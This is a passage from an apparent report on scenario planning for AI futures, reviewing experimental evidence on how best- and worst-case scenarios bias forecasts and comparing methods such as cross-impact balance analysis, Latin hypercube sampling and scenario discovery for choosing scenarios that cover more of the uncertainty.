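The clearest evidence that scenarios can do harm comes from an experiment in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). In it, 68 business students saw twenty weeks of past demand for six phones and tablets. They forecast the next week's demand and decided how many of each product to make, up to 750 in total. Some saw only the figures. Others also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. In one mild worst case, a dispute with a supplier might lead to "somewhat lower demand".

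Goodwin and colleagues had made up the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. The students who read scenarios did worse:

| | Figures only | Mild scenarios | Strong scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected sales from their production plans (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

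Standard forecasting software had an average error of 10.7 units, and the best possible plan would have sold about 696.

The students seem to have paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the other, favoring the best case when demand had just risen above its average. For the steadier products, the last week's demand should not have affected forecasts at all. Yet each unit by which it differed from the average moved forecasts by about 1.06 units without scenarios and 1.52 units with them.

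The scenarios didn't correct the students' overconfidence either. The true standard deviation of demand, a measure of its usual spread, was 12.5 units for some products and 25 for others. The students' answers implied a spread of only about 5 or 6 units in every group, for both kinds of product. Students who had read scenarios still rated their usefulness for forecasting at about 4.3 out of 5. In an older experiment that Goodwin and colleagues cite, optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate.

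This experiment was a harsh test, because the scenarios contained no information about the following week. A good AI scenario may tell readers something they didn't know, and AI progress isn't random noise around a constant. But readers could easily make the same mistake, dwelling on the fast scenario after a month of breakthroughs and on the slow one after a disappointing release.

The students responded about equally to mild and strong language. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020) describes a later study in which 118 people each read only best-case or only worst-case scenarios. There, the strength of the language did affect forecasts, so it may matter more when readers have no opposing scenario to compare.

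An opposing scenario can also push estimates further apart. Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues (2019), in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, asked people to assume a particular scenario would come true and then forecast product demand or a stock market index. Best-case forecasts were higher when people had also seen the worst case, and worst-case forecasts were lower when people had also seen the best case. People who had seen both scenarios were also more confident. Logically, the other scenario should make no difference, since someone told to assume fast AI progress learns nothing relevant from a story about slow progress.

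Experts who see opposite corners side by side may exaggerate the difference between them. This contrast effect can make the set seem to cover a wider range of outcomes than it does, which is a problem for anyone using expert estimates to check whether the corners bound an outcome. A team could test for the effect by showing some experts only one corner each and comparing their estimates with those of experts who see all the corners.

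### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied people much more like the intended users of scenarios. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were considering investments such as highways, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. Each expert read one of four scenarios from a two-by-two grid, discussed it with others who had the same one, and judged the investments. Everyone then heard the conclusions for the other scenarios.

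The experts revised many of their judgements, but their overall confidence barely changed. In the first workshop, they revised 55 percent, and the share they held with the highest certainty stayed at 46 percent. In the second, they revised about 70 percent, and their average confidence went from 81.1 to 81.4 percent.

The scenario each expert read first influenced the direction of the changes. In the second workshop, 47 percent of all changed judgements became more favourable to the investment and 53 percent became less favourable. When the expert's group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 percent of the changes were favourable. When the group had found it wasteful, 69 percent were unfavourable. The organisers had assigned the scenarios at random among experts from similar organisations, so advice about the next 30 years depended partly on luck. The link may be weaker than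 these figures suggest, because the same experts decided which investments were useful in their scenario. Still, a minister who reads only one AI scenario may well come to favour the policies that work well in it.

Experts were less likely to revise the judgements they were most certain about. In the first workshop, after reading one scenario, they revised 56 percent of all their judgements but 36 percent of those they had held with the highest certainty. An extreme scenario may therefore have the least effect on the people who most need to consider it.

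In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and taking more flexible approaches, such as setting funds aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 percent after the experts considered several scenarios. None of the workshops had a control group, and the questionnaire identified which options were more flexible, so some experts may have given the answer they thought was expected.

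*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts in an experiment on managing a fishery. Participants whose decision tool presented scenarios chose strategies that worked well over the whole range of uncertainty more often than participants whose tool presented forecasts. The evidence that scenarios encourage robust plans is therefore better than the evidence that they improve forecasts, which supports the case for stretching more than the case for bounding.

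### How far does "plausible" stretch?

Scenario makers usually ask for extremes that are still plausible, as GO-Science did. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested the effect of that word on 264 graduates whom they recruited online. The participants saw simple or complex diagrams of the causes behind two quantities, monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median British house price. They also saw the figures for August 2021, which were 2,989 deaths and £264,244. They then gave a high and a low value for a month in 2022. The instructions asked some for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones. These are the average gaps between the high and low values:

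| Word used | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

In two of the four columns, people asked for plausible extremes gave a narrower range than people asked for probable ones. Asking for surprising extremes roughly doubled the range for house prices. The result for deaths is less reliable. With the simple diagram, answers varied so much that a few enormous ones may explain the high average. With the complex diagram, asking for surprising extremes produced a range no wider than asking for plausible ones.

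A wider range isn't necessarily better, and Derbyshire and colleagues measured only the width of the ranges, not their accuracy. But AI has already progressed past several endpoints that scenario makers thought plausible. A team could easily ask half its experts for plausible endpoints and the other half for surprising ones, then look closely at any developments that fall only within the second group's range.

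Teams may have a reason to avoid wide ranges, because a team that admits how little it knows may look less competent. Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects*, studied pitches in which project teams present best-case and worst-case cash flows. Decision makers had more confidence in a team's expertise when the two cases were close together.

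### Why a detailed history seems likely

A history of how a future came about is a *conjunction*, a claim that several things all happen. A conjunction can't be more probable than any one of its parts, but people often judge it to be. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) reported a test of 115 professional analysts at a 1982 forecasting conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

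Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them gave contradictory estimates. Those who saw only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion, and could reasonably have raised their estimate if someone had mentioned one. A backcast history can likewise make its end state seem more likely for a good reason, by showing readers a route they had missed, or for a bad one, by adding detail. To help tell these apart, a team could ask readers for the chance of the end state by any route and the chance of that particular history. A reader who gives the history the higher number has made a mistake, because it is only one of the possible routes.

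Readers can also accept every step of a history and still greatly overestimate the probability of the whole. The probabilities multiply, as in the eight-step story earlier, so ten steps at 90 percent each give only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. For the whole history to have a 90 percent chance, each step would need about 99 percent.

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event* (1978), John Carroll asked people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. They then rated victory as more likely for the candidate they had imagined winning. Writers of histories may be especially vulnerable to this effect, because they spend weeks imagining and explaining an end state they chose in advance.

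Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, or less likely if the event is hard to imagine. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining can heighten or lower the perceived likelihood of contracting a disease*, asked students to imagine catching an illness. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who read about vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it. A corner scenario with slow AI progress is fairly easy to picture because it looks like the present. One with systems far more capable than people is much harder to picture, so trying to imagine it could make readers find it less believable, whatever its real probability.

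### Should scenarios come with probabilities?

The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. It wanted to help policymakers understand each possible future and the decisions that could lead there, rather than indicate which paths were more probable. GO-Science doesn't give probabilities either, and doesn't need them for its purpose of testing policies.

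Shell avoided probabilities in its scenarios of the 1970s and 1980s because assigning them assumes a complete list of futures that don't overlap. Five stories about AI are far from a complete list. Any one detailed story is also very unlikely to come true exactly as written, so an accurate probability could lead readers to dismiss a scenario that represents many similar futures.

Another defence of leaving out the numbers is that people find plausibility a more natural idea than probability. *Improving scenario methodology* (Wright, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) cites the conjunction error as support for this view. But omitting them doesn't stop people from making that error, and it makes the error harder for others to notice. The experiment on house prices and deaths also suggests that people treat "plausible" much like "probable".

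The main objection to leaving out probabilities is that readers will supply their own, as many readers of *AI 2027* did when they took its story for a mid-range forecast. Readers given five scenarios without further guidance may treat them as equally likely. In the British set of 2026, two of the five scenarios have the lowest level of AI capability, so equal weights would imply a 40 percent chance of slow progress, which GO-Science never forecast.

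Decisions also require at least a rough judgement of probability. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £20 billion in one of the scenarios. If money is the only concern, the safeguard is worth buying when the chance of that scenario is above 5 percent. A minister who rejects it as too expensive is implicitly judging that the chance is lower.

A sensible compromise is to attach probabilities to clear questions but not to the stories. The Centre's nine factors suit this because each has a threshold. For example, experts could estimate the chance that AI will be able to triple the speed of AI research by 2030, and the team could publish the spread of their answers. The team could also state how likely a future would have to be to change each major decision, as with the 5 percent above.

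A team could test whether readers supply their own probabilities by giving a random half of them the scenarios alone and the other half the scenarios with experts' estimates, then asking everyone how likely slow progress is. If readers who saw only the scenarios in the British set tended to answer about 40 percent, they would probably be basing their answer on the share of scenarios that show slow progress.

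## Which other ways of choosing scenarios cover more of the space?

A handful of corner scenarios leaves most of the driver space unexamined, in AI forecasting and in other fields. In *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration*, Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues (2016) find that both developers and users of most climate and energy studies with only a few scenarios capture just part of the uncertainty. Guivarch et al. distinguish two broad remedies: choosing scenarios for their diversity, and looking for futures in which a plan is vulnerable. Both have drawbacks, and some methods that sound more rigorous than choosing corners still miss reversals.

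### Corners plus a middle

The simplest way to cover more of the space is to add a scenario in the middle. Climate researchers did this in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the successors to the emissions scenarios of 2000. The two axes are how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate. Four of the five pathways sit towards the corners, and the fifth, "Middle of the Road", lies between them.

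Adding a middle scenario requires only one more story and can reveal a danger between the corners, but it tests a single point, like the centre run in an engineering experiment. With five drivers at three levels each, it covers only one of the 211 combinations that aren't corners.

AI teams could also copy how the climate pathways define their axes. The axes measure the difficulty of two problems, so they are closer to outcomes than to drivers. The researchers first decided that they wanted a world where both problems were hard, then asked what population, technology and politics would produce it. An AI team could likewise use the difficulty of preventing a catastrophe as an axis and ask experts what would make prevention hardest. If the experts answer that two evenly matched developers would, that future goes at the end of the axis, even though it is in the interior of the driver space.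 This method still depends on the experts thinking of that future.

### Spreading scenarios over the range

Latin hypercube sampling spreads a fixed number of scenarios evenly along every driver. To choose five scenarios, the team divides each driver's range into five equal slices and uses each slice exactly once. If slices run from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest), one possible sample is:

| Scenario | A | B | C | D | E |
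|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Concentration of control | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The British scenarios of 2026 have capability scores of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 5, so they don't show what happens at 2 or 4. A Latin hypercube would include both without adding a scenario.

A sample that covers every level of each driver can still miss combinations of levels. Suppose the danger is greatest when pace is 5 and concentration is 3. The sample above misses that pair, and a random sample of this kind has only a one-in-five chance of including it. If the danger also depends on a particular level of a third driver, the chance falls to one in 25. All the drivers could also rise together from 1 to 5, leaving the sample with no mixed futures.

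More scenarios would cover more of the space. With 25, a team could include every pair of scores on any two of the six British drivers exactly once. The team wouldn't want to write 25 histories, but it could ask experts one short question about each combination. With a computer model, it could run thousands of combinations.

Other methods choose scenarios that differ from one another as much as possible. The team lists the plausible combinations and defines a distance between them, such as the total difference in their scores. A computer then searches for the set whose two closest members are as far apart as possible. With three drivers and two endpoints each, a good choice of four corners is low-low-low, low-high-high, high-low-high and high-high-low. Any two of these corners differ on two drivers, and for any two drivers, each combination of endpoints appears exactly once.

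By this measure, the British set could be more diverse. Its two closest scenarios, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, differ by a total of 8 points across the six drivers. One could pick five corners that all differ from each other by at least 12 points, although some of them may be implausible.

Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, want such methods to correct conservatism, where every scenario stays close to business as usual, and a lack of balance, where a set arbitrarily mixes cautious scenarios with extreme ones. They applied their method to storylines from climate research and found that the storylines were not maximally diverse.

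However, choosing scenarios for maximum diversity can still select the corners. In a square, the four points that are farthest apart are the corners, and the best five are the corners plus the centre, which is the same layout as the climate pathways. Neither set would reveal a hump on one edge of the square.

The choice of scenarios depends on how the team measures the distance between them. If the team counts only whether two scenarios have different values for a driver, a middle value is as different from each end as the ends are from each other, so the computer no longer favours extremes. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort designed the search in *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (2015) to allow for uncertainty about how people frame the drivers and what they would consider diverse. CGIAR, an international group of agricultural research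 centres, has used the resulting software in regional work on food security and livelihoods.

A less demanding goal is to include every value of every driver in as few scenarios as possible. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* describes a method that keeps the most consistent combinations, then finds the fewest that together cover every value. This would have caught an omission in Britain's 2023 set, which had no scenario with high global cooperation. But if each driver has only two endpoints, two opposite corners can cover them all, and two scenarios are too few to show how the drivers interact.

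Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, tested an optimised search for scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. It did better on those qualities than a scenario matrix, a set of generic archetypes or a clustering method. The result is encouraging, but the search was built to score well on those criteria, and the test used only one simulation, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In that model, residents move house if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Mild preferences can produce sharp segregation, but if residents are too demanding, they never settle and the city stays mixed. The model is therefore a good test for effects that reverse, though it is much simpler than the future of AI.

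### Splitting the axes

An axis whose two ends aren't true opposites leaves out some futures before anyone chooses a corner. *N-factorial scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing each such axis with separate yes-or-no questions.

Roth and colleagues use the example of a published two-by-two grid about digital technology. One axis runs from laissez-faire policy to an active state, and the other from management by business process to management by collaboration. But a country could have both kinds of policy or neither, and both kinds of management or neither. They therefore ask a yes-or-no question about each of the four poles, which gives 2⁴, or 16, combinations. The original grid covers four of them.

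The other 12 include a future with all four features. There is also a "null scenario" with none of them, which reminds the team that the factors it chose may turn out not to matter. The null scenario is a rare attempt to represent the drivers a team has left out, though it doesn't identify them.

The same fix works for the UNDP's axis for the pace of AI adoption, which would become two questions, one about speed and one about fairness. The fix needs no model and would take the team perhaps an hour.

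Roth and colleagues conclude that standard designs systematically omit potentially critical scenarios. Their example shows that a grid can omit many combinations, but they unfold only one grid and don't measure how much the missing futures would have mattered to a decision. The list also grows quickly. Five axes with two poles each would become ten yes-or-no questions with 1,024 combinations of answers, so the team would still have to choose among them. A yes-or-no question can also hide an effect that changes direction partway along an axis. If the question is whether one developer dominates, a world with two evenly matched developers gets the same "no" as a world with twenty.

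### Which values support one another?

Cross-impact balance analysis uses scores instead of the pass or fail of a consistency check. Experts rate how strongly each value of a driver promotes or hinders each value of the other drivers, usually on a scale from −3 to 3. A combination is self-consistent if every driver has the value that the rest of the combination supports most.

Here is an invented example with three drivers. Progress is fast or slow, one developer or many control AI, and governments are in a race or have an agreement. A positive number supports the value at the top of the column, and a negative number supports its opposite:

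| | Fast progress | One developer | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast progress** | | +2 | +2 |
| **Slow progress** | | −1 | −2 |
| **One developer** | −1 | | −1 |
| **Many developers** | +1 | | +1 |
| **Race** | +2 | 0 | |
| **Agreement** | −2 | −1 | |

One possible scenario combines fast progress, one developer and a race. The single developer and the race give progress a total of −1 + 2 = 1, which supports "fast". The totals for the other two drivers are 2 and 1, which support "one developer" and "race", so the combination is consistent. If progress is slow instead, its total is still 1, which supports "fast", so that combination is inconsistent.

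Only two of the eight combinations pass. One has fast progress and a single developer, and the other has slow progress, many developers and an agreement. This result can depend on a single judgement. If the experts decide that fast progress helps newcomers catch up, and change the first +2 in the table to −1, the consistent fast future has many developers instead of one, and no consistent future with a single developer remains.

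The method needs about twice as many judgements as a pairwise check, because fast progress may affect government rivalry differently from how rivalry affects progress. Britain's five drivers, with two endpoints each, would need 80 scores instead of 40 verdicts. The Centre for Future Generations' nine questions would need 288 scores.

*Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version built by the Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre. The model covers the state of the world in 2040 using 11 drivers, such as the economy, conflict, energy and health. Each driver has three to five possible values, 45 in all, which gives 4.05 million combinations. The team made more than 1,800 judgements after 18 months of preliminary work, and found that only 11 combinations were fully consistent.

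Nine of the 11 are so similar that the team treats them as one future, Illiberal Decline, with widespread poverty, authoritarianism and violence. Another, Mad Max, is a general collapse. The last, Hope, has strong democracy, guided economic growth and much greater wellbeing.

The team also traced what the inconsistent combinations turn into as they gradually become more consistent. In the small example above, fast progress with many developers and a race would become fast progress with one developer and a race. In the large model, more than three million combinations end up in Illiberal Decline, about half a million in Mad Max and only about ten thousand in Hope.

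Homer-Dixon and colleagues call the consistent combinations the world's most probable futures, which is a stronger claim than the method justifies. The number of combinations that lead to a future depends partly on how finely the team divided each driver, so it doesn't measure how probable that future is. Stable combinations aren't necessarily the most probable either, because the world in 2040 could be halfway through a change, especially if AI were advancing quickly. A team that keeps only stable combinations may discard a dangerous five-year period.

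The scores are also subjective. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that turning expert intuition into numbers can remove nuance, and they hope that unbiased errors will largely cancel out. They plan to publish the full matrix with a justification for each score, so that anyone can enter different judgements and see what changes, which would be hard to do with scenarios that a group chose in a meeting.

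The method can also reveal futures that a set should have included. In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler applied it to the climate panel's scenarios of 2000. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency and that the set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive development. The second finding fits the surge in emissions of the early 2000s described earlier.

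Cross-impact balance analysis models how drivers influence one another, not how they jointly affect an outcome. It can show that fast progress and a race fit together, but it doesn't estimate the chance of catastrophe when both occur. Because it adds up influences, it also can't easily represent a case where fast progress leads to a race only if there are two leading developers. It can represent some effects that reverse as a driver increases, because each value of a driver has its own scores. For example, experts could say that two leading developers promote a race more strongly than either one or twenty would, but only if the team has included "two leading developers" as a value.

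### Starting from a plan's failures

Scenario discovery begins with a plan and asks when it would fail. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out the method in a 2010 article, "Thinking inside the box", and Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* divides it into three stages:

1. Run a simulation of the plan many times with different driver values, often chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, and mark each run in which the plan misses its goal.
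2. Use an algorithm to find ranges of driver values that contain many of the failures.
3. Check the results and choose the ranges that are worth describing as scenarios.

Each scenario is a "box", a set of limits on a few drivers. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) gives an invented example with two drivers, growth and efficiency. The algorithm finds one group of failures where growth is above 0.5 and efficiency is below 0.4, and another where growth is between 0.25 and 0.4 and efficiency is between 0.6 and 0.9. The second box doesn't reach the end of either driver's range, so a team that looked only at corners would miss it.

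The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a box around all the runs. It repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures in the remaining box. Later it tries adding slices back, in case it has cut too much. The user then chooses from many candidate boxes.

The choice of box depends on its *density*, the share of runs in the box that are failures, and its *coverage*, the share of all failures that the box contains. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs, and a box contains 150 runs, of which 120 are failures. Its density is 80 percent and its coverage is 60 percent. Making the box larger usually raises coverage but lowers density. A third goal is interpretability, which calls for a few boxes with limits on only a few drivers, because a scenario defined by many limits is hard to remember. *Evaluating simulation-derived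 scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which users preferred more accurate results.

Because the algorithm works from calculated outcomes, it can find problems caused by any interaction or reversal in the model. Boxes fit some regions poorly, such as when a plan fails whenever two drivers add up to more than a certain total, but one variant rotates the axes to fit such cases. Another variant groups runs by how they change over time, which would help with the wage models described earlier, where pay can collapse and recover before the final date.

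Finding failures can still take too many runs. If a plan fails only within a particular fifth of each of five drivers' ranges, the failures occupy 0.2⁵, or 0.032 percent, of the driver space. Ten thousand random runs would hit that region about three times. Adaptive sampling reduces the number of runs needed by concentrating later ones where earlier ones gave interesting results. Analysts can also train a faster model to imitate a slow one.

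The more fundamental limitation is that scenario discovery needs a model and can find only the dangers that the model can produce. If the model's equations make risk always rise with competition, a million runs won't show a case where competition lowers it. Uncertain Futures lists tests of whether the algorithm would find the same box in a different sample and whether a limit on a driver could have arisen by chance. These tests check how the algorithm analyzed the model's output, not whether the model resembles the world.

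In *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016) combine scenario discovery with a search for diversity, to find a small set of scenarios that both exposes a plan's weaknesses and covers different futures. If a plan fails in 40 combinations, for example, a team could develop the three that differ most from each other instead of three versions of the same failure.

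Abbass, Bender and colleagues (2009), in *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning*, keep scenarios written by people but examine many versions of each. Their example is a hypothetical army choosing which vehicles to buy. For each scenario, a computer generates different lists of tasks, finds low-cost fleets that can do them, and tests every fleet on the tasks from all the other versions and scenarios. The planners then group similar fleets and check how well each group performs. Abbass and colleagues advise against planning for the average, because each version is a possible future rather than random noise, and against planning only for the worst case, because that can overstate the resources needed. A team forecasting AI could similarly vary the dates and numbers in each of its scenarios to see whether its advice changes.

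### Surveying and clustering AI futures

The AI risk study mentioned in the introduction, with more than 15 million combinations, is *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022). Each of its drivers has three or four values, such as a slow or fast "takeoff" (the speed at which AI becomes far more capable). The researchers asked people with varying expertise to rate the impact and likelihood of each value, and received 42 completed surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood.

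They then paired values from different drivers and averaged their ratings. For example, AGI had an impact of 0.74 and a competitive takeoff 0.50, so the pair scores about 0.6. Removing redundant and inconsistent pairs left 1,120. The researchers used k-means clustering, a standard algorithm, to group pairs with similar scores into four clusters, and turned each cluster into a scenario.

This reduces an enormous list to four stories and uses many more opinions than a workshop could. But averaging removes the interactions a team would want to find. A pair's score always lies between the scores of its two parts, so the method can never show that two fairly harmless developments are dangerous together. Kilian and colleagues also told respondents to rate each value independently. The researchers analysed correlations between the ratings, but these aren't judgements about what a particular combination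 would do.

Clustering by score also groups values that received similar ratings, whether or not one makes the other more likely. The four scenarios range from low to high impact. In the most dangerous, Emergence, AI takes off suddenly during an arms race, and the leading country is in East or South Asia. Respondents rated the impact of leadership by the Asia-Pacific region at 0.66, compared with 0.20 for the United States and Europe. But they also rated the United States and Europe as by far the most likely place for advanced AI to emerge, with a score of 0.78. None of the four scenarios combines a fast takeoff with American or European leadership, a combination that in 2026 looks like the first one a government would want to examine.

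The likelihood scores aren't probabilities either. The scores for advanced AI arriving in under 20 years, in 20 to 40 years and in over 40 years are 0.42, 0.66 and 0.43, which add up to 1.51 rather than 1. Convergence Analysis also points out that the scenarios' predictions can be only as good as the expert opinions behind them.

Convergence Analysis also describes a model by Clarke and colleagues that diagrams the connections between drivers. Its 26 main factors affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through one another, and each has its own smaller model. An analyst can represent a policy as a change to one factor and follow its effects through the diagram. This represents interactions much better than averaging does, but it takes a lot of work, and Convergence Analysis doubts that a fixed diagram can capture something so complex and unprecedented.

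### Asking what would change a forecast

Forecasters can use the conditional trees described earlier to choose events instead of corners. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event, often for 2030, that was at least 10 percent likely and would change that estimate a lot. Assuming that event happened, they named a second event for a later date, and then usually a third. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

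Each interview traces one path of increasingly strong warning signs. A scenario team could write one history around such a path and another in which the first event doesn't happen. The forecaster makes each estimate assuming that the earlier events have occurred, so the tree includes interactions along that path. For instance, a treaty could matter a great deal after an accident but hardly at all without one. A tree can also include an intermediate event, such as one company catching up with another, but only if someone suggests it.

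Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view of extinction risk. The researchers combined these answers into a measure called the *value of information*, which is high when an event is reasonably likely and would change the forecasters' view a lot. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites.

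Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would on average resolve only 6.3 percent of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The best question from the forecasting sites would resolve 0.28 percent. These figures come from very quick estimates, some made in under a minute, by eight forecasters who were relatively sceptical about AI risk. McCaslin and colleagues say the method's main drawback is its high labour costs, and suggest shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions.

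Trees could be more useful to governments if they included policies. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies, because knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening does little to help a minister judge whether a given action would make it less likely.

### Simulation models of AI

Scenario discovery requires a model that can run thousands of times, and AI researchers have started to build suitable ones. Epoch AI's GATE model links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can automate. In the model, automation raises economic output, which pays for more investment. The AI Futures Model, from the group behind *AI 2027*, simulates how automating coding and research speeds up AI progress.

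Suppose a government's retraining programme takes five years to expand and fails if AI takes over more than a fifth of all tasks within any five-year period. An analyst could run a model like GATE 10,000 times with different assumptions about investment, chip prices and how much harder some tasks are to automate than others. The programme's failures might cluster where investment grows moderately but the tasks are all about equally hard, so that AI masters many of them at once. A workshop might well overlook that future because it isn't a corner.

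Such a model would be less useful for a plan that depends on whether governments keep a treaty or voters turn against AI, unless the analyst added those factors. The models also have a short track record. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the main assumptions of influential AI models, publish how much the results change with the inputs, and compare predictions with events.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend Robust Decision Making, the broader approach that includes scenario discovery, for preparing governments for AI crises. They would prioritize capabilities useful in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones. Governments would repeat the exercise whenever conditions crossed warning levels agreed in advance. This is a planning proposal, but the pilot described in the introduction used hand-built scenarios.

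### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Interactions | Effects that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners plus a middle | Judgement | Visible if the set has the right corners | Caught only near the middle |
| Latin hypercube | Judgement for a few scenarios, a model for many | Partly covered, better with more scenarios | May be caught by luck |
| Maximally diverse set | A list of plausible combinations and a measure of distance | Many combinations represented | Often missed, because distance can favour extremes |
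| N-factorial scenarios | Judgement | All yes-or-no combinations listed | Can hide within a single "yes" or "no" |
| Cross-impact balances | Expert scores for every pair of values | Covers influences between drivers, one pair at a time | Covered if experts score middle values |
| Survey and clustering | Many expert ratings | Lost in the averaging | A middle value can have the highest rating |
| Conditional trees | Interviews and forecasts | Covered along each path | Covered if someone names the right event |
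| Scenario discovery | A simulation model and many runs | Any that the model contains | Any that the model contains, given enough runs |

A team that suspects an outcome peaks at middle values of a condition should choose a method that includes those values. If the team worries that several conditions might reinforce one another, it needs a method for judging each combination as a whole.

For most AI questions today, a team has experts but no trustworthy model. It could sensibly start by using cross-impact scores to find combinations that fit together, then ask a few forecasters which intermediate developments would most change their minds. Scenario discovery is better for narrower questions with good data, such as whether the electricity grid could supply new data centres.

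### The case for keeping corners

People still use two-axis grids for AI scenarios, with good reason. In *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 experts on scenarios for how AI could change European innovation and jobs by 2045. Kyosovska and Crichton-Miller (2026) describe the two grids behind those scenarios in *Through the silicon crystal ball*. The axes of the first grid are global governance and whether markets or governments drive research. The axes of the second are whether AI improves exponentially or ever more slowly, and whether it automates tasks or helps people do them.

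Together the two grids have 16 combinations, and the team developed two of them into integrated scenarios. In one, countries coordinate on safety while companies drive research, AI improves exponentially and automation displaces workers. Two scenarios cover little of the space, but they link world politics to changes in the workplace without a simulation or 1,800 scores, and a reader can remember both after one reading.

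Corner scenarios also have the advantage of being easy to criticise. Anyone can object that a grid's axis is badly drawn or that a future is missing, but few ministers could find a doubtful score in the Cascade Institute's matrix or a bad equation in a growth model. Convergence Analysis notes that people can reason directly about a strategy across all the combinations of at most perhaps four to six drivers, and recommends the simpler methods for early research. Even Roth and colleagues accept that a two-by-two grid is adequate when its axes are true opposites and the problem needs only two factors.

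The easiest improvement is to keep the grid and spend another hour on it. The team can split any axis that combines two questions, then ask each expert privately for a future that lies between the corners but would be worse than all of them. If several experts describe two rival companies racing at full speed, the team can add that as a fifth scenario.
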